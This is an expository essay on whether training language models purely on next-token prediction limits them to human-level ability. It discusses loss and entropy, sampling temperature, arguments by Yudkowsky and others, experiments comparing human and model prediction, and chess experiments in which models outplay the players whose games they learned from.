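# Whether pure next-token prediction limits capability, and how synthetic data and RLHF changed the question

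## What next-token prediction is, and what it would mean for it to limit a model

Next-token prediction is the basic training task of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, whether or not the passage is true, clever or useful.

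People wrote most of the text that early models learned from, so one might suspect that a model that learns only to continue such text can at best write as they did. The human-ceiling claim is that a pure predictor, meaning a model trained only by next-token prediction on human-written text, cannot become more capable than the people who wrote its training text. Current leading models are a poor test of this claim because, since 2022, developers have also trained them on text that other models wrote and on rewards for good answers, so their abilities are no longer evidence of what prediction alone can do.

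GPT-3 comes much closer. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens and tested it with no further training. About 60% of those tokens came from a crawl of the public web, 22% from a collection of linked web pages, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. GPT-3 is still only a near-pure predictor, because a program chose part of the text. The team trained a classifier to tell curated writing from raw web pages and kept mostly the pages that scored well. They also weighted the sources, so the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the filtered crawl. GPT-3 therefore learned to predict a selection of human writing tilted towards what OpenAI considered good, and the people who wrote that text were not a random sample of people.

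### From text to probabilities

A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. Guessing one of these at a time sounds like a narrow skill. But the chain rule of probability connects it to whole texts:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. This factorization is exact and holds for any distribution over texts. If mathematicians had written every passage, the probability of their text would factor in the same way, and a system with exactly the right next-token probabilities would produce proofs as good as theirs, and as often.

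*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) defines the true probability of a sequence as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. By this definition, a probable sentence is a typical one, and it may well be false. The paper also distinguishes the true distribution from the corpus, which is a finite sample of it, and from the model. The corpus cannot serve as the model because any passage absent from it would then have probability zero.

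### The loss and its floor

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the model's average surprise at the true next token. If the model gave that token probability q, the surprise is −log₂ q bits: one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, none for certainty. Write p(v) for the true probability of token v in some context and q(v) for the model's. Then

loss = −Σ p(v) log₂ q(v) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

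where H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v) and D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log₂ [p(v) / q(v)].

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is given what came before. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the text, which measures the extra surprise caused by the model's wrong probabilities. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

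Suppose that after "She poured the milk into the" the true probabilities are 0.7 for "cup", 0.2 for "bowl" and 0.1 for "jug", and that a model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.157 bits. The model's loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.737 + 0.1 × 2.322 = 1.280 bits. The difference, 0.123 bits, is the divergence, which is all that further training could remove. The other 1.157 bits would remain even for a predictor with exactly the right probabilities, because people finish the sentence in different ways.

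A model does worse if it puts nearly all its probability on the most common word. If it gives 0.98 to "cup" and 0.01 each to "bowl" and "jug", its loss rises to about 2.01 bits, because the loss is very high in the rare cases when the text continues with "bowl" or "jug". The objective rewards matching the frequencies in the text, including the frequency of any mistakes in it.

### Sampling and temperature

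A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the passage, and runs the model again. Drawing from the unaltered probabilities gives an exact sample of what the model has learned, but the text can be poor. The loss heavily penalises a near-zero probability on any token that does occur, so a trained model spreads a little probability over many unlikely tokens. Aboulalaâ gives 3% as a typical total for these tokens. At that rate, a 500-token passage is almost certain to include at least one implausible choice.

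Developers therefore reshape the distribution before drawing from it. One method discards the tail: for a set of sample poems, Brown and colleagues drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Another method is temperature, a setting T that changes each probability as follows:

new p(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

At T = 1 nothing changes. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and as T grows the distribution flattens. A perfect predictor of the milk sentence gives "cup", "bowl" and "jug" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but at T = 0.5 it produces them 91%, 7% and 2% of the time. The output no longer matches how people write, although the underlying model has a divergence of zero. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) cites findings that a lower temperature improves the quality of generated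 text but makes it less diverse.

### What a limit could be a limit on

Someone who thinks that next-token prediction limits a model might mean that the objective stops rewarding improvement at some point, that training with finite data and compute never gets near that point, or that the text a model generates falls short of what it has learned. Any of these claims can be true without the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

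At the optimum of the objective, the divergence is zero and the loss equals the entropy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies this floor with the loss of the ideal predictor, and more parameters or more training data do not lower it. The floor measures how unpredictable the text is, not the level of human ability. It also depends on how much of the text the model receives. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that conditioning on more data never increases entropy, so a model with a longer context can have a lower floor even though the same people wrote the text.

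Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", partly because the loss weights every token equally, regardless of importance. They suggested learning an objective from people or fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. However, their own measurements did not show the limit. The loss was still falling with compute along nearly the same curve as for smaller models.

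How far training gets is an empirical question. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the reducible part of the loss into error from finite data and error from a finite number of parameters. Training is also not guaranteed to find the best parameters available. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tried to estimate how much models had left to learn. They fitted the loss of many models with a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or compute, and interpreted the constant as the entropy and the shrinking term as the divergence. For images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, the loss of billion-parameter models came close to the fitted constant. For language, they could not meaningfully estimate the entropy even with GPT-3's results, so they could not tell from GPT-3's loss how much it had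 left to learn.

Their image experiments also suggest that a remaining gap of a fraction of a bit can matter a good deal. When they fine-tuned the image models to classify pictures, larger models kept getting better at it even after the prediction loss had nearly levelled off. It is less clear whether this carries over to language. Interpreting the constant as the entropy also assumes that a large enough network could model the data exactly.

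The ability a model shows when sampled depends on the prompt as well as the temperature. LAMBADA is a test in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. With the same parameters, GPT-3 got 76.2% right without examples and 86.4% when the prompt contained a few solved ones in a fill-in-the-blank format. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the passage must end after one word, so the model also gives probability to longer, valid continuations. (Some of the test had leaked into the training data, but the score on the clean part was almost identical.) The lower score therefore understated what GPT-3 had learned from prediction by about ten points.

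### What "next-token predictor" describes

The phrase "next-token predictor" is ambiguous in the same way. It can describe how a model produces text, what it was trained to do, or how it works internally.

Next-token prediction describes the output of nearly all large language models, however they were trained. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan calls it "an engineering fact" and holds that it suffices for solving new reasoning problems. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote him in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, where they argue against his view that this is all the models are. The fact explains little about what a particular model can do. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both emit one token at a time, so this cannot explain why the baseball system is no use for whisking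 eggs. The description also fits every distribution over texts, including an expert's, because the chain rule allows any such distribution to be written as next-token probabilities.

Arguments about training history are harder to settle. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper objects to the idea that chatbots merely guess the next word. She typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3 trained only to predict the next token, and it continued the sentence with invented history. She argues that current chatbots answer the question because developers later trained them to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. A reader replied below the article that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that later training only shifts the probabilities. Both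 are right, because the reader is describing how models produce output and Piper is describing how they are trained.

Piper and the reader still disagree about where the ability comes from. Piper credits almost all of a chatbot's intelligent behaviour to the work done after next-token training, whereas the reader places almost all of the information in the predictor. Testing GPT-2 can't settle this, because it is far smaller than any current chatbot, as Piper concedes, and a bare question is a bad prompt for a model that continues text. GPT-3, also without later training, answered 64.3% of the questions in the trivia test TriviaQA with no examples in the prompt, and 71.2% with a few. So a predictor's failure to answer a bare question is weak evidence that it lacks the answer.

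Grzankowski and colleagues side with Piper on what to call the trained system. They argue that a thing's function depends on what its makers designed or redesigned it to do. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers reworked it for play. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water, and it remains a water displacer however many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody redesigned it for that. A chatbot is like Play-Doh because its makers reworked it through fine-tuning and training on human feedback. By this criterion, a pure predictor that people happen to use for answering questions is still just a predictor, like WD-40.

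Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's reply to Piper's commenters, is about models' inner workings. He notes that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. In the same way, prediction can shape a network without describing the computation the network performs. His best example is work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating those curves. This is good evidence that a prediction task can produce a mechanism that looks nothing like word-association statistics. It doesn't show how capable such mechanisms can become, so it doesn't answer the human-ceiling claim,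 which concerns training history.

### The stages of training in a current model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents a recent family of open models. Its largest model went through these stages:

1. In pretraining, the network learned next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and multilingual text, some of it synthetic, that is, produced by models or other programs.
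2. In mid-training, the team continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, and lengthened the context to 512,000 tokens.
3. In reinforcement learning, they trained a separate expert model for each of five domains, using a verifier to score each attempt and updating the model to favour the successful ones.
4. In merging, they combined the parameters of the five experts into a single model.
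5. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the merged model on demonstrations aimed at the weaknesses that testing had revealed.

Many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model fitted to people's preferences between answers. The K2 flagship had no separate stage of this kind. The model that pretraining produces is usually called a "base model". In 2020 that meant nearly the same thing as "pure predictor", but it no longer does, because pretraining data can include synthetic text. The K2 Team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the pretraining stage alone.

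## Whether predicting human text stops rewarding skill at the human level

There is a reasonable mathematical argument for the human-ceiling claim. Since the loss is lowest when a model matches the text exactly, a perfect predictor of human writing would write just as people do, including their mistakes. On this view, we should not expect a model to acquire an ability that the process generating its data lacks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), a paper on what models with limited computing power can learn from data, describes this view and rejects it.

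Defenders of the claim can accept that a predictor may write better than the average author. The training text includes the best authors' work, and a model that has fully learned the text can write like them when the context calls for it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues against the version of the claim that sets the ceiling at the smartest author. According to this version, the objective has nothing further to reward once a model can do whatever that author can do.

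### Predicting a writer and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) replied that predicting a writer's next word can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose that a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list multiplied two primes they had chosen, which takes a few seconds. A model reading the page reaches 8633 first, so it must factor that number to predict 89.

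If the page gave the factors first, the model would only have to multiply. The extra difficulty comes from the order of the text, which gives a result before the steps that led to it. Much human writing has this order. Textbooks state a theorem before its proof, and research papers usually give their findings in the abstract.

In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, someone asked to make up words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker could have made up any words, but a predictor's loss depends on the probability it gave to "mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read the speaker's entire social media history and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. If "mongo" were one token in a vocabulary of 50,000, this mind's loss on that token would be 2.3 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for a model that gave every token the same probability. The objective therefore keeps rewarding insight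 into the speaker long after the model can invent equally good nonsense.

People also make mistakes without having to predict them, but a predictor does better if it can tell which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself. He also notes that people spend hours or days on text that a model must predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token.

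*From Entropy to Epiplexity* tests a small version of this idea with Rule 30, a simple rule that turns one row of black and white cells into the next. Applying the rule is easy when the whole row is visible. The researchers hid some of the input, so the model had to infer the missing bits, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of bits hidden. By the paper's measure, the model acquired more structure with a few bits hidden than with none, but this increase disappeared when too many were hidden. So a predictor can learn more than is needed to generate the data, provided it can still solve the harder problem of inferring what is hidden.

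### Text as a record of the world

People wrote most of the training text, but some of its content depends on events they did not control. Researchers reporting the results of an experiment may not have known beforehand how it would turn out, and no journalist could have predicted most of the events in a newspaper. A model that predicted these passages well would need to know something about enzymes or elections as well as about writers. Yudkowsky credits this idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described text as a shadow of the processes that cause it.

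Published games between chess engines are the clearest case where predicting text rewards skill above the human level. Stockfish, a leading engine, plays far better than any human, and the web contains many of its games. To predict its moves accurately, a model would have to play chess at about its level. This is true even if a person typed in or uploaded the games.

A defender of the human-ceiling claim could fairly reply that a program produced these games, and that a pure predictor trains only on human-written text. Without the engine games, the model has to predict moves by people such as Magnus Carlsen. This takes a deep understanding of chess, but it rewards playing as humans do. (Whether a model can still play better than the people whose games it learned from is a separate question, about how it combines their moves.) The reply works less well for scientific results, because nature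 determines the measurements that people write down.

The pseudonymous writer janus draws a more general conclusion from viewing a language model as a simulator, a system that has learned how the situations described in text tend to develop and can run new ones forward from a prompt. On this view, the limit on what a model can learn is the structure of the world implied by all the data together, not the ability of the best single writer. Suppose one author reports which enzyme a drug blocks, and another describes patients who lack that enzyme. Neither says what the drug does to patients, but a model would predict a third author's trial results better if it combined the two. Even without such combinations, a model that matched every specialist in their own field would be more capable than any one of them.

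Yudkowsky dislikes the word "simulator" because he thinks working out exactly who is speaking is harder than speaking as that person. The disagreement matters little here, since neither takes the best writer's skill as the limit. The bound janus proposes is generous, because people know a great deal that nobody has written down, and the same text may be compatible with many different worlds. Janus allows that the structure may be hard to extract, and that training may stop short because the crucial predictions are too hard to learn or because the text contains too little information to make them.

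### How much the argument establishes

The argument so far concerns only what the objective rewards. *quick thoughts on language models* (2023) accepts that the made-up words show that the limit of next-token prediction is far beyond human performance, but finds it unclear that scaling up current methods would get anywhere close to that limit.

The primes example has the same weakness. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT models will not factor products of large primes. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor a product with many hundreds of digits in a practical amount of time, so no realistic model will learn to do it, however much this would lower the loss. One commenter asked readers to imagine playing rock-paper-scissors after seeing an encrypted version of the opponent's move. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in one sense harder than proving Fermat's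 last theorem. But if a trained system wins a third of the time, as random play would, you can't infer how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, accepts Yudkowsky's conclusion but thinks one step of the argument fails. Yudkowsky had written that the training task is "harder than being an actual human" and called this a mathematical truth. Kulveit objects that human brains also have a prediction task, since part of what they do is minimise errors in predicting sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. For example, a friend of his analysed data for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which requires a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Kulveit thinks the real differences between people and GPT models are the data they predict, their architecture and the limits on their resources. He adds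 that these limits affect which predictions are worth learning. Copying the process that produces a writer's systematic mistakes is often the way to predict them with the fewest resources, while predicting random mistakes would be like predicting lottery numbers.

Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant to compare the two tasks in the abstract, and agreed that such a comparison would be false. He had been replying to people who think that training on human text cannot produce abilities that humans lack. Another reader later took the disputed sentence to mean that the task is harder than doing it at a human level, and added that this is true of practically all tasks, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading.

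On this reading he is right, but his claim is weak. Almost any task leaves room for performance above the human level, and that alone is no reason to expect a system trained on the task to reach that level. The argument does refute the view that the objective stops rewarding improvement at the human level, but it doesn't establish how far training will get.

It also leaves open where a model's ability comes from. A commenter proposed comparing a prompt that asks a model to predict the outcome of a news story with one that asks it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second prompt gives better answers, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human reasoning. The commenter expected each prompt to be better in some ways, since models also have tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. The more a model depends on copied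 reasoning, the less its performance supports the idea that it has figured out how the world works on its own.

### People and models at the same game

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested whether training takes models past the human level at prediction. They ran two experiments in which people and models predicted the same web text.

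One experiment measured how often people's single best guess at the next token was right. Sixty participants, some of them staff or advisers of the AI safety lab Redwood Research, worked through random passages, guessing each token and seeing the answer before guessing the next. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 got 56%, and even GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, did better than every participant. Practice seemed to help little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

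Part of the gap may exist because the participants were unfamiliar with tokens, which often split words in odd places. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. It is hard to know how much of the reduction came from excluding split words, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models tend to predict better than people do.

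The other experiment estimated the participants' loss. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the researchers asked for comparisons. Participants read the beginning of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token, the true one and one that GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, had generated. They then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the true one. Write r(x, y) for how many times as likely people consider token x as the true token y. The probability they give to the true token is then

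h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary, including y itself. If there were only three tokens, and people considered the other two half and a quarter as likely as the true one, h(y) would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. The researchers estimated the full sum from a small sample of tokens, on the assumption that all participants shared the same probabilities. Across 1,640 comparisons, people had a higher loss than GPT-2-small.

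This estimate is weaker evidence than the guessing game. The method tends to underestimate the loss of anyone who predicts very differently from GPT-2-small, which favoured the participants. But some participants found the scoring confusing, and the coarse scale kept them from giving very high or very low probabilities. People may also be worse at stating probabilities than at predicting words. Shlegeris and colleagues say that some people might beat GPT-2-small with enough practice, or even GPT-Neo-1.3B, which is about ten times as large, but they think it very unlikely that anyone could beat much larger models.

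A reader of the team's earlier write-up, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), objected that the game does not measure what the brain can predict. A person's brain may predict words very well during reading even if the person cannot turn those predictions into answers on a website. The reader argued that GPT-3 would also do badly if it had to play the game through a robot with a camera, without further training.

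Evidence from reading times partly answers this objection, because readers do not have to report their predictions. People read predictable words faster. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, compared reading times with the predictions of many models. More accurate models matched human reading better up to a point, beyond which the match became worse. The stronger models assign the words higher probabilities than human readers seem to. Reading time is an indirect measure that depends on more than prediction, but this result agrees with the experiments.

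Oh and Linzen attribute the models' advantage mainly to memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, whereas developers train some models on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has learned where Elvis Presley was born can predict "Tupelo" where many readers cannot. Models also recall the text in their context almost perfectly, and when a passage repeats, they give the repeated words probabilities close to one. Much of their measured advantage therefore seems to come from knowing more names and phrases and forgetting less. Models do predict text better than individual people, but this is little evidence that they can make the kinds of difficult inferences in Yudkowsky's examples.

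### Why better predictors were not better writers

GPT-2 predicted the next token better than people do but wrote less coherent text. Writing requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires giving the right probability to every plausible one, including trivial choices such as "big" or "large". *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* suggests that a model of the same size trained only to write coherently would write better and predict worse, because it could use all its capacity to produce one sensible continuation.

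Because the loss weights every token equally, small gains on thousands of word choices can also make up for a serious contradiction that a reader will notice. When the model writes, it has to continue from its own mistakes. For this reason, Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the write-up, objected to calling the models superhuman at "language modeling". He argued that if engineers trained a robot to copy tennis players, most people would call it human-level once it played as well as a person, not once it could predict a player's next muscle movement.

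Better prediction alone does not close this gap, because an accurate predictor of a mediocre author writes mediocre text. Suppose that in a certain chess position, weak players make a particular blunder 60% of the time and find the best move 10% of the time. When predicting their games, a model has the lowest loss if it gives those moves probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. It may have learned to recognise the best move, which could help it estimate how often weak players miss it. But if its moves are sampled from its unaltered probabilities, it will still blunder 60% of the time. If it put nearly all its probability on the best move, it would play better chess but have a higher loss.

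## How a predictor can outperform the people whose text it learned from

Weak chess players often make different mistakes in the same position. When they do, a model trained only to predict the moves in their games can outplay them.

### Averaging out individual mistakes

Suppose players find the best move in some position 40% of the time and make each of three different mistakes 20% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor of their moves also finds the best move 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature helps because the best move is more common than any single mistake. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the share of the best move rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

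This amounts to a vote among the players. They were wrong most of the time, but the best move still won because their wrong votes were split three ways. Lowering the temperature makes the most common move more likely, whether or not it is the best one, so it hurts when the players tend to make the same mistake. If half of their moves are the same mistake, 30% are the best move and 20% are some other move, the model finds the best move 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% of the time at 0.5, and almost never as the temperature approaches zero.

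Beating the typical player is also easier than beating the best one. In the example where voting works, it may be that 40% of the players always find the best move and the others never do. The model then only matches the good players in this position. It can beat them overall only if there are other positions where they go wrong and the most common move is right.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out the general conditions. By their definition, a model transcends its sources if its average reward is higher than that of the best single source, where the reward is any score for the quality of an answer. They assume that k experts all face the same kinds of input and contribute equally to the training data. With unlimited data, a model that minimises the loss learns the average of the experts' probabilities:

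f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Sampling from this average at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best expert, because the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. Under these assumptions, transcendence therefore requires a lower temperature. A low enough temperature achieves it if and only if the model's most likely answer to each input earns more on average than the best expert does.

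A single expert who usually answers correctly but sometimes picks at random meets this condition. So does a group of specialists who each answer perfectly in their own area and guess elsewhere. Suppose that ten specialists each cover a different tenth of all chess positions, and that every position has 30 legal moves. In any position, one specialist plays the best move and nine choose at random, so on average the best move has a probability of 13% and every other move 3%. Each specialist finds the best move in only 13% of positions overall, whereas the model at near-zero temperature finds it in all of them. This works because the random guesses are spread over many moves, but real people who don't know an answer often make the same guess.

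### Chess models that outplayed their sources

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three 50-million-parameter models on games from the chess website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. All three were ordinary next-token predictors that read each game as text, one character at a time, without being given a board, the rules or player ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the engine Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

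At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but the model with the cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. The first two exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. By the usual rating formula, the model with the cap of 1000 should score more than 90% against the strongest players in its training data.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where the gain came from. They took 100 games that the model with the cap of 1000 had played against Stockfish at its weakest setting in the test. They then used Stockfish to evaluate the moves the model would choose in the same positions at different temperatures.

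| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The average gain of about two percentage points came largely from a few positions, and in some of these the chance of winning rose by more than five points. We should expect this if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that most of their peers would have avoided.

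The researchers think the third model failed because its data was not diverse enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. If stronger players all lack some piece of chess knowledge, voting can't supply it. To check the diversity of the data, the researchers measured the entropy of players' choices in positions that occurred more than 100 times. Entropy was lower in the datasets with higher rating caps, which means those players' moves varied less.

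That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Moves also vary less when more players find the right one, and the measurement leaves out most middle-game positions, which occur only once. The models' size may also have mattered. Both successful models ended up near 1500, the rating that the third could not exceed, and the same pattern would appear if models this small couldn't play much better than that from the move list alone. Transformers in general don't have this limit. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a blitz rating of 2895 for a larger one, although it learned from an engine's evaluations.

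The evidence from language is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles, but that result doesn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models generally agree more with the majority label of three human coders than with the individual coders. A model that had learned the typical judgement would do this, but so would almost any competent annotator, because majority labels contain less noise than individual ones.

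Zhang and colleagues caution that cancelling errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a commentary in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, similarly treats the chess models as a way of extracting what a group of players collectively knew, not as reasoners in their own right.

### Finding the person who knows

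People tend to write about what they know, which gives a predictor another way to outperform them. Suppose that a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and that a cryptographer does the reverse. If each wrote half of the text on both subjects, a perfect predictor at a temperature of 1 would be right 60% of the time, the same as each person's average across the two subjects. If each instead wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the predictor would beat both of them at the same temperature, because it would be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time.

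Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection". They distinguish it from "skill denoising", their name for averaging out errors, and from "skill generalization", which means combining knowledge that no single source holds. For two experts a and b, they prove that selection at an unaltered temperature can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

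Here r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x, g(a | x) is the share of the text on that question that a wrote, and E is the average over test questions. The condition requires that, on the whole, experts who are better at a question write more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and wrote more about everything, the condition would hold, but mixing in the cryptographer's answers would make the model worse than the lawyer.

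The researchers tested their three routes in an invented world with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about this world. The names were fictional, so the models could not have learned the facts during pretraining. In the averaging experiment, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and held random wrong beliefs about the rest. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. In the selection experiment, each expert's areas of expertise together covered 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better when the experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

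Selection fails when the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the example of astrology. A predictor that answers questions about insects like an entomologist will answer questions about star signs like an astrologer. He suggests that conspiracy theories and partisan politics may have the same problem.

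The model also has to be capable of what the expert does. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model with a rating of about 1890 that its developers fine-tuned separately on the games of 14 players, including the grandmasters Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So. Every version stayed within 40 points of the original, and the Nakamura version was, if anything, slightly weaker. Training a model to imitate a grandmaster therefore doesn't guarantee that it will play as well as one, although more data might have helped, since there were only thousands of games per player.

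### Combining what different people know

Selection works only if someone knew the answer. Suppose instead that one expert on the invented world writes that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another writes that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither expert can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that learned both facts could.

Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps, so that the model could learn what a two-step answer looks like. They then asked two-step questions for which one expert knew the first step and a different expert knew the second. The model answered 34% correctly. The best shortcut they considered, guessing the most common entity of the right type, gets 20%. Adding paragraphs with more varied wording raised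 the model's score to 37%.

So the model was combining facts to some extent, but poorly, given that it had learned nearly all the single facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model might learn to combine facts because this takes less storage. A model that memorises two-step examples has to store each one separately, while one that chains facts stores only the single facts and the chaining procedure, which takes a fixed amount of storage. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn to chain once there are more two-step examples than single facts. This experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 facts, so the model should already have learned to chain unless the procedure takes a lot of storage. The low score suggests that real training favours simple solutions less strongly than the argument assumes.

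When the model could name the intermediate entity before answering, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Naming the entity first turns the task back into selection, because at least one expert knew the answer to each step. So a predictor's ability to combine what different experts know depends partly on whether it is allowed to write out its steps.

Examples from ordinary language models usually combine less knowledge than they seem to. Cunningham mentions that GPT-3 answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although Catalan made up only 0.02% of its training text. He infers that it could answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could. Even if he is right, someone already knew the answers in another language, and the model only translated them.

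### Asking for someone wiser than the authors

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction can only match human performance. Sutskever thought it could do better. He argued that a model that predicts people well must understand the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind their behaviour, and so should be able to predict how someone with a new combination of traits would behave. That could include a person with great insight, wisdom and capability, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

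One objection is that a model prompted to speak as a person of superhuman wisdom would predict what people imagine such a person would say. Most text about people like this is fiction, and novelists who invent a genius have to write the genius's lines themselves. Training rewards the model for matching those lines, so a prompt that asks for a genius may produce a novelist's idea of one.

Whether the model could do better depends on what it learned from imitating many people. The LessWrong forum post *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn* sets out several hypotheses. In one, the model infers what kind of person wrote the prompt, then activates that kind of person's knowledge and abilities and suppresses the rest. If so, the model may be unable to imitate anyone wiser than the people whose text it learned from. In another, the model has a single general understanding of the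 world and uses it to predict what a particular author would believe and write. A better prompt might then draw out more understanding than any of those people had.

Evidence from chess supports a modest version of the second hypothesis. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts people's moves from the board and the players' ratings. They collected over a million positions in which it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Using simple classifiers, they detected threats and other chess concepts in the model's internal states with about 96% accuracy, whatever rating it was imitating. They then retrained only the final layer to choose the best move. With the rating set below 1200, the model's share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

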